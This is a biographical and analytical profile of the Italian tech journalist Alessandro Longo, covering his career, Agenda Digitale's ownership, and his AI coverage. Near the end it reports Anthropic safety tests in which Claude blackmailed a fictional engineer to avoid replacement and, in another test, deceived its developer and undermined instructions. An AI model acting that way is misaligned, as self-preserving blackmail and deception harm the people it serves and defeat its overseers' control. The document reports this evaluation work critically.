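# Alessandro Longo, Italian technology journalist and director of Agenda Digitale

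## His career and the subjects he covers

Alessandro Longo is an Italian journalist who writes about digital technology for general readers. Since 2003 he has worked for the national press, chiefly *La Repubblica*, one of the main general dailies, and *Il Sole 24 Ore*, the leading financial daily. He also directs two online publications, Agendadigitale.eu ("Agenda Digitale") and Cybersecurity360, has written a manual on artificial intelligence, and appears as a guest expert on television and radio. He is not the pianist and composer Alessandro Longo (1864–1945), who is remembered for his edition of Domenico Scarlatti's keyboard sonatas.

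Most of the public facts about his career come from two short notices. One is *Alessandro Longo*, his speaker page for the International Journalism Festival, an annual event in Perugia. The other is an unsigned biography in English. Longo probably supplied the text of the festival page himself, since festivals usually get such notices from their speakers and this one calls Agenda Digitale "il magazine di riferimento", roughly the magazine everyone in the field turns to. The page is safest read as his own account, more reliable for posts and dates than for praise.

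### Two titles in Italian press law

The festival introduces Longo as a *giornalista professionista*, which is a legal status in Italy. Law 69 of 1963 set up the Order of Journalists, the profession's public body, and divided its register into *professionisti*, who practise journalism exclusively and continuously, and *pubblicisti*, who do regular paid journalism but may have another occupation. To join the professional list, a candidate must complete eighteen months of traineeship, in a newsroom or through a school that the Order recognises, and then pass a written and oral state examination. Members must respect the substantial truth of the facts, correct their errors and protect confidential sources. The Order can censure, suspend or strike off those who do not.

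A *direttore responsabile* is the editor who is legally responsible for a publication. Italy's 1948 press law (Law 47) requires every newspaper or periodical to have one, and the owner names the editor when registering the title with the local court. Under Article 57 of the penal code, if a reporter defames someone in print and the editor negligently failed to exercise the control that would have prevented it, the editor is also guilty and faces the penalty for that crime reduced by up to a third. The editor must also publish corrections from people whom an article has wronged. Parliament extended the registration rules to online periodicals in 2001, and since 2018 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, has applied Article 57 to the editors of online newspapers too. The festival's page uses only the word *direttore* for Longo's posts, which in everyday usage means editor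 in chief.

### From 2003 to the present

Longo was born in Taranto in 1976 and began writing for the leading national titles in 2003. The festival describes his work for *Il Sole 24 Ore* and *La Repubblica* as a long-standing weekly collaboration. According to the unsigned biography, he has also contributed regularly since 2003 to the news weekly *L'Espresso*, which the festival's page doesn't mention. A *collaborazione* in Italian journalism is usually freelance work, so the word does not imply a staff post. The heading of the festival's page doesn't settle whether he held one, because it calls him a journalist of "la Repubblica.eu", mistakenly adding the ending of his magazine's web address to the newspaper's name.

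His book on internet telephony was published in 2005. He became director of Agenda Digitale in 2012 and of Cybersecurity360 in 2018, and the first edition of his AI manual came out in 2020. He continued his newspaper work alongside these roles. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Technology* page has an article on Chinese AI under his byline, dated 26 June 2026. This confirms that he still writes for the newspaper, but it doesn't show when he started or how often he contributes.

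Neither notice gives his education or place of training. The title *professionista* implies only that he met the Order's requirements and passed its examination.

According to the unsigned biography, he has written more than a thousand articles for *La Repubblica* and around a hundred investigative features that ran on the front pages of that paper and *Il Sole 24 Ore*. The footnote for the first figure links to the search page of *La Repubblica*'s archive, accessed in June 2020. The figure is plausible, since a thousand articles between 2003 and mid-2020 is slightly more than one a week, which fits the weekly rhythm described on the festival's page. But a search for his name would also return articles about him and about the Scarlatti editor of the same name, so a raw count of results would be too high.

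The front-page figure is less well supported. Its footnote leads to one image from a press review at the Education Ministry, which could show at most that he has had a front-page story. A hundred front-page stories over the same period would mean about six a year. That is possible for a reporter whose subjects include phone bills and data breaches, but the claim is unconfirmed.

### Telecoms, public services, privacy and security

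The festival lists Longo's main subjects as telecommunications, the digital agenda, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, privacy and digital public administration. The list includes no titles or dates, so it doesn't show what he argued about these subjects. All of them except AI are connected, and some Italian background makes the connection easier to see.

Italy opened its fixed-line telecoms market to competition in 1998, but Telecom Italia, the former monopolist, kept the copper lines into people's homes, and its rivals had to rent them. Much of the telecoms news since then has been about the rental terms, and later about who would pay to lay fibre in places too small to be profitable. Broadband also comes first in the digital agenda, the European and Italian public programme for fast networks, online public services and digital skills.

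Digital public administration is the part of that programme that citizens deal with directly. Since 2016, Italians have been able to use SPID, a single digital identity, to log in to tax, pension and health services that previously had separate credentials. A reporter on this beat has to explain the rules and why some offices still ask for paper forms.

Italy began regulating privacy with a 1996 law that created the data protection authority, the Garante. In May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and the Garante gained the power to fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Longo was covering cybersecurity well before the government set up the national cybersecurity agency in 2021. He took over Cybersecurity360 in 2018, and his biography cites a Swiss radio programme from January 2016 about terrorism and computer networks.

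### The 2005 book on internet telephony

Longo's work on telecommunications includes *Come si fa a telefonare gratis, o quasi, con internet* ("How to phone for free, or almost, over the internet"), which came out in 2005, when internet calling was just reaching ordinary households.

Internet telephony, or VoIP (voice over internet protocol), works without a dedicated line between two callers. The *VoIP HOWTO*, a technical guide, explains how. A converter at the speaker's end turns the voice into digital data. Software divides the data into packets, each with a header that controls its passage across the network and a payload that holds the speech. A second converter at the other end turns the data back into sound. Digital speech tolerates noise better than an analogue signal, and software can compress it to use less bandwidth.

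Internet calls are cheaper because speech travels in packets over a connection the household already pays for. A traditional phone company charged by the minute, with higher rates for longer distances, and often added a fee when the other person picked up (the *scatto alla risposta*) and a monthly line rental. If both people are at computers, another minute costs next to nothing, whatever the distance.

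None of this was new in 2005, but there was now Skype, a free program that anyone could install. Sgubbi, in a University of Bologna thesis, dates its first version to August 2003 and traces it to the people behind Kazaa, a file-sharing service. Skype adopted Kazaa's peer-to-peer design, in which users' computers do much of the network's work. By the autumn of 2005 the Italian industry was trying to decide how much of the excitement to believe. In *VoIP P2P*, a talk at a business forum in Rome that October, Salvadori (2005) headed one slide "Internet telephony, nothing really new" and asked what the effect on business would be once the hype had passed. Two months later an Italian computer magazine gave its cover to free calls "with and without the computer", a sign that readers could already buy devices that made such calls without a computer.

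The "o quasi" in Longo's title fits the offers available to callers. In *VoipStunt*, a January blog post, Fortuna (2006) described the terms of one such service. Only customers who had bought five euros of credit could make unlimited free calls within Italy and to some other countries, and those calls did not use up the credit. Trial users were supposed to get one minute per call, though the post includes a report of much longer calls without any payment.

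Calls from the internet to an ordinary telephone cost money because the receiving network charges for completing them, and mobile networks charged far more than fixed ones. The gap was still clear in 2011, the year Microsoft bought Skype. The news site Blitz Quotidiano then rated Messagenet, an Italian provider, the cheapest of the services it compared, at 2.4 cents a minute to landlines and 11.88 cents to mobiles, with no rental or connection fee. Households that mostly called relatives at home or abroad gained much more than those that mostly called mobiles.

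Cassandra Crossing's *Che il VoIP mangi la privacy*, an Italian column on digital rights, praised Skype's sound quality and ease of use but raised privacy concerns. Skype's code was closed, its protocols were secret, and the company published almost no technical documentation, so outsiders had no good way to check what happened to a conversation in transit. The column attributed the savings to a telephone market that had been "bloccato" (locked) until 2004, six years after its formal opening. If that is right, Longo's book came out about a year after Italian callers began to have a real choice.

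According to the unsigned biography, this was the first Italian book on internet telephony. The claim has no footnote, and no independent source confirms it. The technology was about ten years old by then, so an earlier manual for engineers could have been published. The claim is more plausible if it refers only to guides for ordinary callers, who had little reason to want one before Skype.

The savings later extended to mobile phones. Blitz Quotidiano, summarising an article by Alessio Caprodossi in *Il Messaggero*, reported that Italians could make mobile calls over the internet at little or no cost, and that services first designed for computers were reducing mobile operators' revenue. At the time, Italy had 94.65 million active SIM cards and just over 60 million people.

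### Broadcasting and public speaking

Longo also explains this sort of change on air to people who do not follow technology. The festival says he appears frequently as an expert on programmes of Rai, the public broadcaster, including the television news Tg1 and its special reports, the radio news Gr1, the morning show *Unomattina*, the current affairs programme *Agorà* and the consumer programme *Mi manda Rai3*. Outside Rai, it lists *Striscia la notizia*, a satirical news show with an audience in the millions, and the commercial stations Radio Kiss Kiss and RTL.

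Few dates are available. The unsigned biography places his first television appearances in 2002, a year before he began working for the national press. As evidence that he appeared on Rai 1, it cites a page about the 20 March 2016 edition of *Unomattina in famiglia*, the weekend version of the morning show. It also calls him a "technical evangelist", a software industry job title for someone who promotes a company's technology, but uses the term to describe his appearances as a guest.

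According to his biography, Longo regularly takes part in Swiss radio programmes, but the only one it cites is the 12 January 2016 edition of *Millevoci*, a talk show on Rete Uno, the first Italian-language channel of Swiss public radio. Its topic was "Cyberincognite del terrorismo contemporaneo" ("Cyber-unknowns of contemporary terrorism"). The International Journalism Festival lists Longo as a past speaker but does not give a year.

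## Agenda Digitale and the other publications he directs

Longo became director of Agenda Digitale in 2012, when Italy was just starting the programme the publication is named after. The European Commission had presented its Digital Agenda for Europe in May 2010. It wanted every European to have basic broadband by 2013. By 2020, it wanted everyone to have access to a connection of 30 megabits per second and half of all households to subscribe to 100 megabits per second or more. It also wanted half of all citizens to be using online public services by 2015.

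Italy started further behind than most countries, and in 2011 more than a third of Italians aged 16 to 74 had never used the internet. Mario Monti's government set up a steering group for an Italian digital agenda in March 2012, and in June it created an agency, AgID, to carry the agenda out. In October it issued Decree-law 179, which covered electronic health records, open data, electronic payments and a digital address where citizens could receive official letters. Many of these measures needed further regulations before they changed anything for the public, so a specialist magazine would have years of ministry work to report on.

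Agenda Digitale has always supported digitising Italy. An issue of its journal, *I Quaderni di Agendadigitale.eu* ("The Agendadigitale.eu notebooks"), gave the aim as accompanying the country towards "la necessaria rivoluzione digitale" (the necessary digital revolution), with articles by experts in several disciplines (Agendadigitale.eu, 2019). This allows for disagreement about how to do so, and the same issue includes articles critical of Facebook's planned currency and of "techno-capitalism".

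### Who owns the magazine

The magazine developed within Digital360, a Milan company. According to Digital360's *Rapporto di Sostenibilità biennio 2024-2025 e Relazione di Impatto 2025*, professors at the Politecnico di Milano, the city's technical university, founded the company in 2012 to connect businesses, public bodies and technology suppliers. If the festival's date for Longo's appointment is right, the magazine is at least as old as the company. It is unclear whether Digital360 launched the magazine or took it over.

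By 2017 Agenda Digitale was one of Digital360's main titles. In the Borsa Italiana interview *L’ad Rangone racconta la PMI che punta sull’offerta B2B* (2017), Andrea Rangone, the group's co-founder and chief executive, named it as one of five examples of its publications and said the group published about 1,300 articles a month. Digital360's annual turnover had risen from €1.3 million to €12.8 million in five years, and the company had just floated on the Milan exchange's market for small firms. It left the exchange in 2023, when the fund Three Hills Capital Partners invested. For 2025 it reported revenue of €140 million and 1,248 staff and collaborators in eight countries, most of them in businesses other than publishing.

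The current owner is harder to establish. The December 2025 issue of the *Quaderni* still lists Digital360 as the publisher. But in a report its board approved five months later, Digital360 states that its publishing arm, Network Digital360, was part of the group only until 2024 and is now an associated company in which it holds 25%. The *Quaderni* imprint may be out of date, since its publishing details are identical to those of 2019.

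The network also seems to have changed its name. Digital360 (2021) called it the largest network of online titles on digital innovation. *Industry 4.0 360 Summit 2025* (2025), a page from the sustainability business magazine ESG360, makes almost the same claim for a company called Nextwork360. Another ESG360 event notice (2025) lists ZeroUno, which Rangone had named alongside Agenda Digitale in 2017, as a Nextwork360 title. Agenda Digitale probably belongs to Nextwork360 now too, but neither page mentions it.

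### Who writes and who edits

Outside specialists are central to the magazine. In December 2025 its journal carried work by philosophers, sociologists, constitutional lawyers, a doctoral student who is also an expert at the national cybersecurity agency, and Andrea Laudadio, who runs the training academy at TIM, formerly Telecom Italia (Agendadigitale.eu, 2025). Regular columnists include Marco Calamari, a privacy and computer forensics consultant (Agendadigitale.eu, *Marco Calamari*). He once complained about Skype's secret protocols in his column, Cassandra Crossing.

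The permanent staff is small. In 2019 the newsroom list included two people below Longo, senior web editor Alessandra Talarico and web editor Nicoletta Pisanu. Digital360's *Junior web editor* (2024), a job advertisement covering all the network's titles, gives an idea of the daily work. The recruit would write news from various sources, optimise articles for search engines, revise and upload texts and pictures, and track traffic. Candidates had to have studied communication or journalism and have a basic knowledge of ChatGPT.

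No public source describes how Longo shares decisions with his editors. As *direttore responsabile*, he must exercise control over everything the magazine publishes. The only written procedure, for the *Quaderni*, directs authors to the magazine's general email address but doesn't specify who approves topics.

### An outside contributor on whether language models think

The December 2025 issue opens with *Gli LLM pensano?* ("Do LLMs think?") by Riccardo Manzotti, professor of theoretical philosophy at IULM University in Milan. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Manzotti argues against computer scientists who say that such programs only guess the next word and therefore don't think. He calls them "next-tokenisti", after the tokens, or pieces of words, that the programs predict.

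Manzotti first accuses the sceptics of changing their standard whenever a machine meets it. In 2014 a program posing as a Ukrainian boy convinced a third of the judges in a Turing test, and critics at once declared that this was not real intelligence. They responded the same way when later models passed by wider margins. Manzotti sees thought as a way of describing what a system can do, and argues that there is no extra ingredient called thought in neurons either. If two systems give the same answers, he sees no point in asking which of them reached those answers by thinking. Many philosophers would reject that premise, because a vast table of stored replies could in principle give the same answers too.

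His better argument is that sceptics compare different levels when they set the basic mechanism of a language model, the calculation of probabilities, against the overall behaviour of a person. One could just as unfairly compare a single neuron with the overall behaviour of a language model and conclude that people are less intelligent, since a neuron cannot speak. A fair comparison would be between the two mechanisms or between the two behaviours. This argument removes one common reason for denying that language models think, though it doesn't prove that they do.

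The article is weaker where Manzotti turns to the machinery. He quotes the central formula of the Transformer, the design on which these models run:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

He wrongly describes V as a portion of the training text, and Q and K as matrices that training adjusts until they can regenerate it. The model computes all three from whatever text it is processing, giving each token a query (Q), a key (K) and a value (V). The formula compares queries with keys, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix the values. Training adjusts the separate parameters that produce Q, K and V.

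The mistake does not affect the argument about levels, but a specialist should have caught it. The journal's referees include at least two people who work on AI, Antonio Chella of Palermo and Guido Vetere of Sapienza in Rome. The issue does not indicate who, if anyone, reviewed this article.

### *I Quaderni di Agendadigitale.eu*

The *Quaderni*, the magazine's academic journal, come out every four months and are free to read. Number 2 covers May to August 2019 and number 21 is dated December 2025, which matches three issues a year since the start of 2019.

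Both issues have the same submission rules. Authors agree the topic and length with the magazine beforehand and send an abstract of about 500 characters (some 75 words). The finished text should be 6,000 to 20,000 characters (roughly 900 to 3,000 words) unless the magazine agrees to more. Even the upper limit is short for a research article. References follow the sixth edition of APA style, but the headlines and summaries resemble those of a news site. The 2019 issue opens with an essay on journalism's role in public debate whose introduction ends "Vediamo come" ("Let's see how").

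In its rules, the journal also invites authors to consider its earlier articles and cite them where relevant. Many journals do this, though it can inflate their citation counts. Both issues list the referees and their fields, but not how many referees read each article or whether they know who wrote it.

The journal's leadership and scientific committee changed more than its rules did. Paolo Ferri, who teaches educational technology at Milano-Bicocca, and Mario Morcellini, a sociologist of communication at Sapienza, were "executive editors" in 2019 and are now "scientific directors". In 2019 Alessandro Perego of the Politecnico chaired a scientific committee with four members from Bocconi, Milan's business and economics university, and four more from the Politecnico. By 2025 the committee had no chair and nobody from either university. Most of its members were sociologists and media scholars,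 and the committee's title included "Area XIV", the Italian university classification for political and social sciences. Another member was Michele Mirabella, a television presenter who teaches science communication.

The journal has also grown, from ten articles in the 2019 issue to twenty-one in the 2025 issue. Seven of the 2025 articles are in a new section on digital law, and six of those are by people at Roma Tre University. Artificial intelligence appears in ten of the 2025 titles and in none of the 2019 titles, where the closest was a piece about fear of robots. Production is a little rough, and the 2025 contents list has a word processor error message in place of one article's page number.

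### Cybersecurity360 and Forumpa.it

Digital360 launched Cybersecurity360 in May 2018 with Longo as director. Engage (2018), a marketing trade publication, reported that it would explain the technical and legal sides of security and help companies find business opportunities in the field. It would also gather security articles from the group's other publications, then more than forty websites and newsletters. Engage's article confirms the date on the festival's page and shows that Longo was already directing Agenda Digitale.

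Consultants from P4I, Digital360's consulting firm, which sells security services, had a formal role in the new publication. Alessio Pennasilico was its scientific head, and other P4I experts answered readers' questions in a column called "Esperto Risponde" ("The expert replies").

An older notice names Longo as editor of Forumpa.it, the website of Forum PA, a long-running annual event on public administration. Digital360 acquired the event's organiser, FPA, before floating in 2017. The festival's page and the 2018 launch report list his other roles but not this one. He may have held it for a time, but nothing suggests that he holds it now.

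The latest dated evidence that Longo directs Agenda Digitale is the December 2025 issue of the *Quaderni*, which names him as *direttore responsabile*. For Cybersecurity360, the latest evidence is an undated International Journalism Festival page, which must be from 2021 or later because it mentions a 2021 edition of his book. He probably still held both posts in 2026, though the evidence for Agenda Digitale is much stronger.

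### How Digital360 earns its money

In the 2017 interview with Borsa Italiana, Rangone explained how articles lead to revenue. The publications attract managers and officials who want to understand a technology. Digital360 offers them webinars, events and white papers (short explanatory reports), and with their consent it records what interests them. If someone seems a serious prospect, a call centre phones to check and can arrange a meeting with one or more suppliers. Marketers call this lead generation. Readers who don't yet know what they need can hire the group's consultants instead.

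The magazines therefore do more than carry advertisements. On an undated web page from when the group had two divisions (it now has three), Digital360 called the network "the basis" of its marketing services for technology companies and a way to find new clients for both divisions. This model continued after the change of ownership, at least abroad. In an October 2025 brochure, Innovación Digital 360 (2025), a Latin American title of Nextwork360, offers technology companies brand recognition and "generación de demanda" (demand generation).

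This creates two possible conflicts of interest for Agenda Digitale. Technology suppliers want good coverage from the network that finds them customers. A Digital360 division also advises ministries, local authorities and health services, including on projects under Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan. The magazine reports on the same public bodies. This second conflict is weaker if Digital360 now owns only a quarter of the publisher. No available source documents a client or advertiser changing what the magazine published.

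The *Quaderni* also have ties to the company. Raffaello Balocco of the Politecnico was a referee in both issues, and Digital360 lists him on its board in 2024, but the journal gives only his university affiliation. Perego, the former committee chair, joined that board in 2025. The referees also include five officials of Agcom, the communications regulator, and one from the Garante, two authorities whose decisions the magazine covers. The journal states these officials' affiliations, and some overlap is hard to avoid because Italy has a limited number of specialists in these fields.

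The interviewer asked Rangone whether commercial needs might steer the journalism. He denied it, saying the whole process starts from the user's needs. He acknowledged that readers also receive information about the suppliers for whom the group runs events, but insisted that this is all done transparently. Rangone was vouching for a service he sells, and he gave no rule that an outsider could check. Digital360 revised its ethics code in July 2024 around six values, including integrity and transparency, but its summary of the code contains nothing specific to journalism.

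A firmer safeguard is the Order of Journalists' rule that its members, including Longo, must keep advertising distinguishable from news. The rule doesn't bind the professors, lawyers and consultants who write for him, so readers depend on the affiliations listed with their bylines. Laudadio's byline, for example, lists his job at TIM.

The magazine does publish attacks on the technology business. In recent headlines, Calamari mocks the "favole" (fairy tales) that he thinks keep an AI investment bubble from bursting, and describes toys with built-in AI as a way to mine children for data. These pieces are good evidence that a columnist can be rude about the industry in general, but weaker evidence of how the magazine would treat an Italian supplier that had just paid for a webinar.

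## His book and articles on artificial intelligence

Longo's longest work on AI is *Intelligenza artificiale. L'impatto sulle nostre vite, diritti e libertà* ("Artificial intelligence: the impact on our lives, rights and freedoms"), which he wrote with the lawyer Guido Scorza. Mondadori, one of Italy's largest publishers, published it in 2020 and a second edition in 2021. According to the author's note in Scorza and Massimi's *AI Act, il regolamento europeo sull'intelligenza artificiale*, Scorza had been legal adviser to the minister for innovation and handled regulatory affairs for the digital team in the prime minister's office. In July 2020 parliament elected him to the four-member board of the Garante.

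There is little reliable public information about the book's chapters or its use in universities, so its title and date are the best guides to its approach. In 2020, Italian lawyers who worried about AI were mostly thinking of systems that sort, score and recommend. The General Data Protection Regulation already gave people some protection against important decisions made by software alone. In a well-known Italian case, the Education Ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, sending some of them far from home. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that the people affected must be able to learn how such an algorithm works and challenge it before a judge.

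ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after both editions of the book. It has no single purpose, so nobody can judge its effect on rights from its purpose alone. Scorza soon faced this problem as a regulator. In March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. The order relied on the 2018 privacy rules, which suggests that a rights-based approach from before ChatGPT has aged better than a technical description of AI from the same period would have.

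### The AI Act and its postponement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 on the assumption that regulators could rank each system by the risk of its use. Legislators later added separate duties for general-purpose models in response to ChatGPT.

The Act has four tiers. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows high-risk uses, including software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit, but requires risk management, good data, records and human oversight. For chatbots and deepfakes, it requires that people be told they are dealing with a machine or a fabricated image. Most other uses, such as spam filters, carry no new obligations.

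The high-risk tier works much like European product safety law. According to AgID (2026), Italy's digital agency, the law sets the requirements and technical standards fill in the detail. A company that follows the officially published standards is presumed to meet the law. Depending on the product, either the company or an independent body checks compliance.

This arrangement depends on standards that were not ready. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with most high-risk duties due on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, attributes the delays to late standards and compliance tools, and to member states that were slow to appoint their authorities. *Digital Omnibus e AI Act* (Ferrari, 2026) reports that Parliament and the Council reached a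 provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted the package in June.

Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply with the AI Act, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. L'Indipendente's *L'AI Act ancora non c'è ma Bruxelles ha già allentato le norme* (2026) calls the delay an eternity given how fast AI is changing, and reports that many civil society groups are unhappy with the result. By contrast, a critic in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay only gives Brussels more time.

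The postponement is narrower than some headlines implied. Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) point out that the package also bans additional practices, and they advise companies to keep mapping and classifying their systems. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ai Act, cosa slitta e cosa cambia davvero per aziende e startup* (2026), the lawyer Giulio Coraggio says the new calendar leaves responsibilities unchanged. Longo has no known connection to that guide.

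Only one comment on the Act can be confidently attributed to Longo. It comes at the end of *Kimi K2*, an article from about July 2025 on a Chinese model, where he observes that European regulation has moved quickly while European industry still cannot produce models on the same scale. He judges that the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha are not enough to close the gap, because others have far more computing power and data. He doesn't blame the Act for this or ask for its repeal.

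Aleph Alpha's example supports him, since the company had moved away from competing on large models in 2024. The best reply is that Europe's influence comes not only from building its own models but also from the Act, which binds American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, a market too large for them to ignore. Longo's remark about speed is also less convincing than it was, because although Europe passed its law quickly, the duties that matter most for people's rights will now take effect more than three years after the law came into force.

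### Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI

Longo wrote about AI's dangers again in January 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Longo's article for *Il Sole 24 Ore* is mostly about the essay's warnings, whereas Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies.

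In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns*, Longo relays Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, meaning AI systems that work on their own at the level of Nobel Prize winners. He then describes the dangers. AI could automate a large share of junior office jobs. The greatest fear, as Longo presents it, is that AI could help a few people plan a biological attack that once only a state could have carried out. Authoritarian governments, above all China, could use AI for surveillance. AI companies could manipulate public opinion or put pressure on politicians, and the profits at stake make limits hard to impose.

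Amodei expects AI to surpass people in almost every intellectual activity within a few years, but Longo notes that Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, doubts that current technology can do it. Longo leaves out LeCun's reason, which is that systems trained mainly to predict text don't acquire a good enough model of the physical world. Longo also writes that the latest US employment figures don't seem to support Amodei's view on jobs, though he mentions a suspicion that AI is slowing the hiring of young people in technical roles.

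The second counterweight is more useful because readers can check it, but it is limited, since national employment can hold up while employers hire fewer beginners. By May, Longo was citing a report from Anitec-Assinform, the Italian digital industry association, that found fewer openings and lower pay for junior workers in the United States and Britain. He had changed his position in response to the evidence, but he had also made Amodei's forecast sound more certain. Amodei had said that AI *could* eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, while Longo's May article said that half of these jobs *will* be gone in 2030.

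In January he had erred slightly in the other direction, by understating a claim. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, quotes Amodei's phrase "the single most serious national security threat", which Longo gives as one of the most serious. Longo's text is available in English only as a machine translation, so such a small difference may come from the translation.

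The larger difference is in emphasis. Amodei treats misalignment, the possibility that an AI system will pursue aims its makers did not intend, as a danger in its own right. In its summary, UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* calls it his primary concern and describes his answer, which is to train the model on a central document of values that Anthropic calls a constitution. Longo mentions the constitution only in connection with biological weapons. He gives misalignment little more than a sentence near the end, where he writes that Anthropic's AI tried to blackmail researchers to avoid being shut down.

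That sentence omits context needed to judge the episode. Anthropic described the test in its May 2025 safety report on the model Claude Opus 4. The testers asked Claude to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair. Even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, it did so in 84% of the runs.

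The victim was therefore a fictional engineer, not a researcher, and the testers had deliberately left Claude little choice except blackmail or acceptance. When it had more options, Claude tended to plead with the people in charge. The result is still disturbing, because nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone. But it is evidence of what a model may do under contrived pressure, and Longo's wording could give the impression that Claude tried to blackmail real Anthropic staff. Other examples in the essay include a test, summarised by the company blog Everywan, in which training data portrayed Anthropic as evil and Claude then deceived the company and undermined its instructions.

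### Fear of technology and fear of power

Longo expresses his own opinions most clearly in *Più che l'Ia a far paura è il potere* ("Power is more frightening than AI"), published in L'Espresso on 8 May 2026. He opens with a young Texan who wrote a letter calling AI an existential threat and then threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He then turns to American towns that oppose data centres. The council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected one because of its water and energy use, its noise and the few permanent jobs it offered. Maine's legislature voted to suspend data centre construction for a year, but the governor blocked the law.

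The title's idea comes from Oreste Pollicino, a constitutional lawyer at Bocconi, who tells Longo that people fear the power that is reorganising itself through technology, not the technology itself. Roberta Bracciale, a sociologist at Pisa, says people feel that institutions have abandoned them. The main warning comes from the economist Stefano da Empoli, who says that countries that refuse AI out of fear or ignorance will become less productive, and that workers will lose jobs and wages as a result. Longo thinks this may be the bigger problem for Italy, which ranks near the bottom in Europe for AI use.

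His own conclusion is "A mancare è la politica, insomma" (what is missing, in short, is politics). He says the people affected by AI have no say, and blames this partly on what he calls Donald Trump's bulldozer approach and its influence in Europe. He endorses a programme by Giovanni Boccia Artieri, a sociologist at Urbino, which calls for audits that outsiders can use, labour policies for the transition and wider education about AI. Longo calls this formula clear and long known, and says the hard part is carrying it out, but he offers no plan for doing so. In the meantime he expects more social anger and more uncritical rejection of technology, which he regards as two aspects of the same thing.

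The argument fits some of his examples better than others. The Texan's letter, as Longo describes it, was about the technology and human survival, the fear that the title plays down. Politics was also present in Chandler and Maine, where elected bodies debated data centres and voted on them. Longo could answer that a town council can refuse a building but has no say over layoffs at Meta or the release of a new model. That is a fair answer, and his more precise complaint would then be that the public institutions that do respond are too small or too local for the decisions that worry people.

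In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, and gave it to some fifty large companies and the American and British governments, but not to the European Union. Longo worries first about Europe's dependence on others. He also worries that a similar model, perhaps a Chinese one, will sooner or later be available to everyone, including terrorists and criminals. He attributes that prediction to "all the experts" without naming any.

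### Chinese models before GLM-5.2

Longo's articles on Chinese AI are mainly about open-weight models, which users can download. The *Kimi K2* article contains his best explanation of why Chinese companies give these models away. American restrictions had left the companies short of the advanced chips needed to serve large numbers of users, and Longo found Kimi K2 and its predecessor DeepSeek slower than ChatGPT when he tried them on their makers' own servers. Foreign hosts that can buy the chips can run a downloadable model for customers, which gets around the shortage. Downloadable models also give Beijing influence in regions such as Central Asia and the Middle East, where a cheap model that users can adapt is attractive.

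His technical details are much less reliable. He says Kimi K2 can take in two million tokens at once, more than fifteen times as many as its American rivals. The published limit was 128,000, the same as GPT-4o's. Moonshot AI, which made Kimi K2, had advertised an older Kimi chatbot as able to read two million Chinese characters, and he may have confused the two.

He also overstates the price gap. He compares Kimi's 15 cents per million input tokens with $15 for Claude Opus 4, a hundredfold difference. But Moonshot charged 15 cents only for text its servers had already stored from an earlier request. New text cost 60 cents, which makes the difference twenty-fivefold. That is still a large saving, but a company budgeting from the article would have expected an input bill a quarter of the real one.

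By the spring of 2026 Longo had become more cautious about benchmarks and price. In *AI, China changes pace*, he argues that comparing single models misses the point, since Chinese companies are now building whole platforms for businesses. Of the four he describes, DeepSeek offers control and low cost, Alibaba's Qwen gives developers a range of models, Tencent provides a component inside existing office tools, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a way to test AI on a huge public. His descriptions closely follow the companies' own positioning, and he gives no evidence from customers. His most practical judgement is that a cheap open model isn't enough, because a business also needs skills, controls and a way to connect the model to its existing systems.

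### GLM-5.2 and one-tenth of the cost

*Open, affordable and Chinese*, his article in Il Sole 24 Ore of 26 June 2026, is about GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. He ranks it first among open models. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, supported that ranking in July, concluding that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

Longo reports that GLM-5.2 costs about one-tenth as much as the leading American models. Suppose a company gives a model one million tokens to read and gets 200,000 tokens back. At the prices he quotes, the bill would be:

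| Model | Input | Output | Total | Compared with GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $0.88 | $2.28 | |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 | $11.00 | 4.8 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 | 8.8 times |

GLM-5.2 therefore costs about a ninth as much as Fable 5 and a fifth as much as GPT-5.5. The ratio depends on the job, because output prices differ more than input prices do. GLM-5.2 costs one-tenth as much as Fable 5 once the output is about two-thirds as long as the input. It never costs that little relative to GPT-5.5, because even GPT-5.5's output price is only 6.8 times GLM-5.2's. The "one-tenth" figure is closest to correct for Fable 5, which Longo notes was unavailable when he wrote.

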